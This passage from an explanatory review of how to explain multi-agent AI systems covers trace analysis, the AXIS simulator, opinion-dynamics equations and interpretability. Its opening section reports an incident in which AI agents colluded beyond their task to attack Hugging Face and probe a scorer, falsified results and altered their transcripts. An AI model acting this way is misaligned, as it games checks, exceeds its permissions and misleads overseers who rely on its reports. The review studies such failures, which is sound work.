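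Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues report that "recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. The investigators think that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved what the group did. That is the right comparison for a claim of emergence, but their view is not based on a test with single agents.

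They conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Those agents still wanted the scorer to pass them, and they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. A trace is well suited to finding this kind of cause, because the false belief appears in the agents' reasoning and explains a lot of activity that would otherwise seem pointless.

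Zhu and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may not reflect the computation behind an output. In this case, however, the agents' actions support their stated motive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that most activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack went into projects to fool the scorer.

It is harder to say why so many agents joined. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% soon took part. They recognised that this was outside their task, but in their reasoning they mentioned the benefit to the group and a wish to help their "peers". But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators analysed only those that had used the board, so the 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the board and stayed. Explaining why these agents joined and others did not would also require transcripts from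 the others.

The records were also incomplete, because some agents had communicated elsewhere and many transcripts had small gaps. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained results that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out others that were better hidden.

A further reason for doubt was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, was one of the models involved in the incident. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying that they had noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They considered it less reliable than human researchers and found its work hard to check.

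Even a perfect reading of the traces could not have settled every question of cause. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, after all the main coordinators' runs had ended and the attack had revealed little of use about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues mention both reasons, but one sequence of events isn't enough to determine how much each mattered. Experiments could help, such as rerunning the group without its coordinators or telling the agents that nobody checks their methods. The investigators could not run these with the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

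### Putting questions to a simulator

Where a good simulator exists, one can rerun the group as often as necessary. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model decide which reruns to try. Their system, AXIS, explains the actions of simulated self-driving cars:

1. A user asks a question, such as why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane.
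2. The language model receives a description of what that vehicle observed and sends a query to the simulator. It can remove a vehicle, add one, make one carry out a manoeuvre from a given time, or ask what a vehicle was doing.
3. The simulator runs the altered scene, and the other vehicles react. It returns their movements and the original vehicle's rewards, for example for safety and speed.
4. The language model writes a provisional explanation. It then sends another query or stops, after at most ten rounds.
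5. It combines what it has learned into a final answer.

In one scene, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right, and vehicle 0 changes lanes. When AXIS removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. When AXIS keeps vehicle 1 and makes vehicle 0 stay in its lane, vehicle 0 drives more slowly and less safely. The resulting explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes to avoid being held up by vehicle 1. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1's explanation was that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

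Unlike Tang and colleagues' replays, these reruns let the other vehicles respond to a change. To measure how much the reruns improve the explanations, Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten scenes with up to five vehicles, comparing AXIS with the same models working from the description alone. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for its agreement with an expert's and used it to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. In the table, the number before each arrow is the result without the simulator.

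| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, by about 7% to 21%. (The paper's text says 7.67% to 17.83%, which doesn't match its table.) Averaged over the five models, accuracy rose from 52% to about 66% on goals and from 53% to 57% on next actions. With no explanation, the judge scored 56% on goals and 53% on next actions. The explanations written without the simulator therefore didn't help the judge make predictions, while those from AXIS helped with goals and made little difference to actions.

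The reported gain in correctness is probably too high. AXIS writes an explanation in every round, and Gyevnár and colleagues reported the one the judge rated best for correctness and user preference combined. The best of five noisy ratings will usually be higher than a single rating, even if the explanations are equally good. A fairer comparison would use the last explanation or give the baseline several attempts too. Also, no people rated the explanations.

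AXIS did poorly when another driver behaved irrationally or when a building hid a vehicle. The language models seemed to treat every driver as rational, so they never queried the simulator about one who wasn't. A simulator can only test the scenarios it is given. Each question also concerned a single vehicle's action, so the results don't show how well the method would explain a traffic jam.

### Growing a pattern from rules

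Simulation can also start from the agents' rules and try to produce the collective pattern. In a 1999 article, *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, the social scientist Joshua Epstein argued that explaining how a social pattern emerges requires growing it. This means placing simulated agents in a plausible setting, giving them only local rules and letting the pattern arise from their interactions.

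Epstein claimed that growing a pattern is necessary to explain it, though people sometimes take him to mean that it is enough. He called a set of rules that produces the pattern a candidate explanation, because other rules might produce it too.

Several different rules could produce the riot in the square. All 100 people riot if their thresholds run from 0 to 99, or if one person has a threshold of 0 and the other 99 have thresholds of 1. They also all riot if they ignore one another and riot when a siren sounds. If we know only that all 100 people rioted, we can't tell which rule they followed, and a more detailed simulation wouldn't help.

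More evidence can distinguish between explanations that predict the same final riot. In the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the number of rioters rises by one each round, so it takes 100 rounds for everyone to join. In the crowd with one threshold of 0 and 99 thresholds of 1, the number jumps from 1 to 100 in the second round. With the siren, everyone comes out at once. A simulation that must match the whole course of events is therefore easier to refute than one that must match only the ending. Another test would be to replace one person and see whether the riot still grows.

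Researchers can also measure the rules before running the simulation. This is hard with people, but they can test a language-model agent in thousands of invented situations, as in Flint and colleagues' work on the naming game. Flint and colleagues did not choose the agent's responses to fit the outcome, so the objection is much weaker against their result. It still applies inside the agent, where different mechanisms could produce the same responses.

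It is also doubtful that explaining a pattern always requires growing it in a simulation. A few large-scale variables might be enough to explain a group of agents, as they are for the flow of water.

### A few variables for the whole group

De Marzo and colleagues' experiments on conformity provide the material for a model with a single variable of this kind. It is m, the first opinion's lead as a share of the group. Their curve P(m) gives the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion, and depends on the strength of conformity β and the agent's own bias h. In a large group, the curve leads to an equation for how m changes. Suppose each agent answers once, on average, per unit of time. The agents that answer then pull m towards 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(β(m + h)):

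dm/dt = tanh(β(m + h)) − m

The group stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. If h is 0 and β is less than 1, this happens only at an even split. If β is greater than 1, the even split becomes unstable and the group moves towards near-agreement on one side or the other.

A bias towards the first opinion can remove the resting point on the other side. A large group can stay trapped in the opinion its members disfavour only if β is greater than 1 and h is smaller than

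h* = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This is where the limit of about 0.27 for β = 2 comes from. Other values are as follows:

| Conformity β | Largest bias at which a group can stay trapped |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | never trapped |
| 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.43 |

De Marzo and colleagues successfully tested this boundary in groups that started with 95% of their members on the disfavoured side. This is good evidence for the model because the test concerned whole runs, while the curve describes single choices.

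The equation also predicts a tipping point, an unstable resting point that lies at about 72% support for the second opinion when β = 2 and h = 0.2. A large group that starts with 75% support for the second opinion should drift up to 94%, while one that starts with 65% should swing to the first opinion and end with 99% support for it. Starting groups on either side of 72% would be a more demanding test than starting them all at 95%.

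A trapped group can escape by chance because random choices make m fluctuate. These fluctuations shrink as the group grows, so larger groups tend to stay trapped longer. For the same β and h, the typical escape time grows roughly in proportion to e^(0.039N), where N is the number of agents, so adding 100 agents multiplies it by about 50. A group of 50 might escape fairly soon under conditions that would trap 1,000 agents practically for ever. This assumes that β and h stay the same in larger groups. Agents reading a longer list of opinions may respond differently, so one would need to measure both again at each size.

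The model comes close to the compact description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, since we can predict the group's future from m without knowing who holds which opinion. But the experiment's design makes this much easier. The agents are identical, remember nothing and see everybody, so little else can affect the outcome.

A change in who sees whom can make m inadequate for predicting a group's behaviour. Suppose 100 agents are split between two rooms of 50 and each agent sees only its own room, with β set to 2 and h to 0. The value of m is 0 both when each room is evenly split and when the two rooms unanimously hold opposite opinions. In the first case each room soon moves towards agreement, but in the second both rooms stay close to where they are. Predicting this group therefore takes two variables, one for each room. With memory, the number can rise much further, and Flint and colleagues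 needed 1,365 for the naming game. The smallest sufficient number of variables therefore has to be found for each group.

### Looking inside each agent

The model of the group takes β and h as given, and explaining them means studying the agents. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose using the tools that researchers already apply to the internals of single networks. They have in mind agents that learn together by reinforcement, and suggest several uses:

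- Compare the agents' internal representations to find those with similar roles, which may form a team.
- Find the parts of a message that most affect the agent that receives it.
- Where agents have invented their own signals, change the signals or the activations they cause to work out what they mean.
- Add a pattern to the agents' activations to make them more cooperative or to spread them over different goals.

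These are research directions, and Poupart and colleagues report no experiments. They also warn that internal explanations can create illusions and often predict little, and that there are no known correct explanations to check them against.

A group model could provide such a check. Suppose researchers found an internal feature that seemed to make agents conform, and weakening it lowered β from 2 to 0.8. With h at 0.2, the equation predicts that a group stuck on the second opinion would switch and settle at about 76% support for the first. If the group did so, the feature would help to explain β, which in turn would explain the group's behaviour. The test would require access to every agent's activations, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models.

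### Designing systems that people can investigate

The July investigators had to reconstruct events from records that nobody had designed for the purpose. Zhu and colleagues, who want developers to build in oversight from the start, give three reasons why explanations of separate components are hard to combine:

- The explanations have different units. One method highlights pixels, another gives weights to words, and a third lists actions, so there is no common scale on which to compare an error in perception with a bad choice of tool.
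- Errors take time to show. A mistake in perception might restrict the agent's reasoning two steps later, affect its choice of tool after four steps and cause a failure only after seven.
- A system may serve many users at once, which makes it hard to tell which request failed and whether the cause was a bad decision or a shortage of computing resources.

They also reject SHAP for scoring the components of an agent system, because most combinations of components can't function. For example, a planner has no input without perception. This objection is too strong, because a combination that fails can be given a value of 0, and if four components are all essential, each gets a Shapley value of ¼. The problem is that the same scores would also be correct for four components that each contributed a quarter of the result independently, just as AND and the average had the same scores.

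Their own plan has three parts. Developers would build tools into their platforms that trace causes over time and keep simultaneous requests apart. Researchers would judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures. Regulators would require evidence about whole systems, including how their components coordinate, as well as about each component.

It is not yet known whether such systems would fail less often. One of Zhu and colleagues' suggestions, to use test systems with deliberately built-in faults, would help with the problem of labels in Who&When, because the cause of each failure would be known without having to infer it from a log.

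More openness does not always help. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish information given to people from information given to the agents. Agents with shared goals can use the extra information to cooperate. Agents with conflicting goals may use it to pursue their own interests more efficiently, or may hide their plans from one another, which can leave the whole group worse off. Agents may also tamper with their records, as the July agents did with their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. A system built for accountability would therefore need to keep its records where the agents can't alter them.

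The table compares the approaches.

| Approach | What it answers | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | What happened, in what order and for what stated reasons | Complete, unaltered logs and a reliable reader | Whether a different step would have changed the outcome |
| Simulation | What would have happened under other conditions | The agents or their measured rules, and surroundings that one can reset | Possibilities nobody tries, and other rules with the same result |
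| Macro-level models | Where a group will settle and when it will tip | A few variables that are enough to predict the group, and measured responses | Individual histories, and why agents respond as they do |
| Activation-level tools | What inside an agent produces its responses | Access to the agents' activations | How the responses combine in a group |
| System-wide accountability | How an error passed between components | Records and monitoring designed in from the start | Evidence, so far, that it prevents failures |
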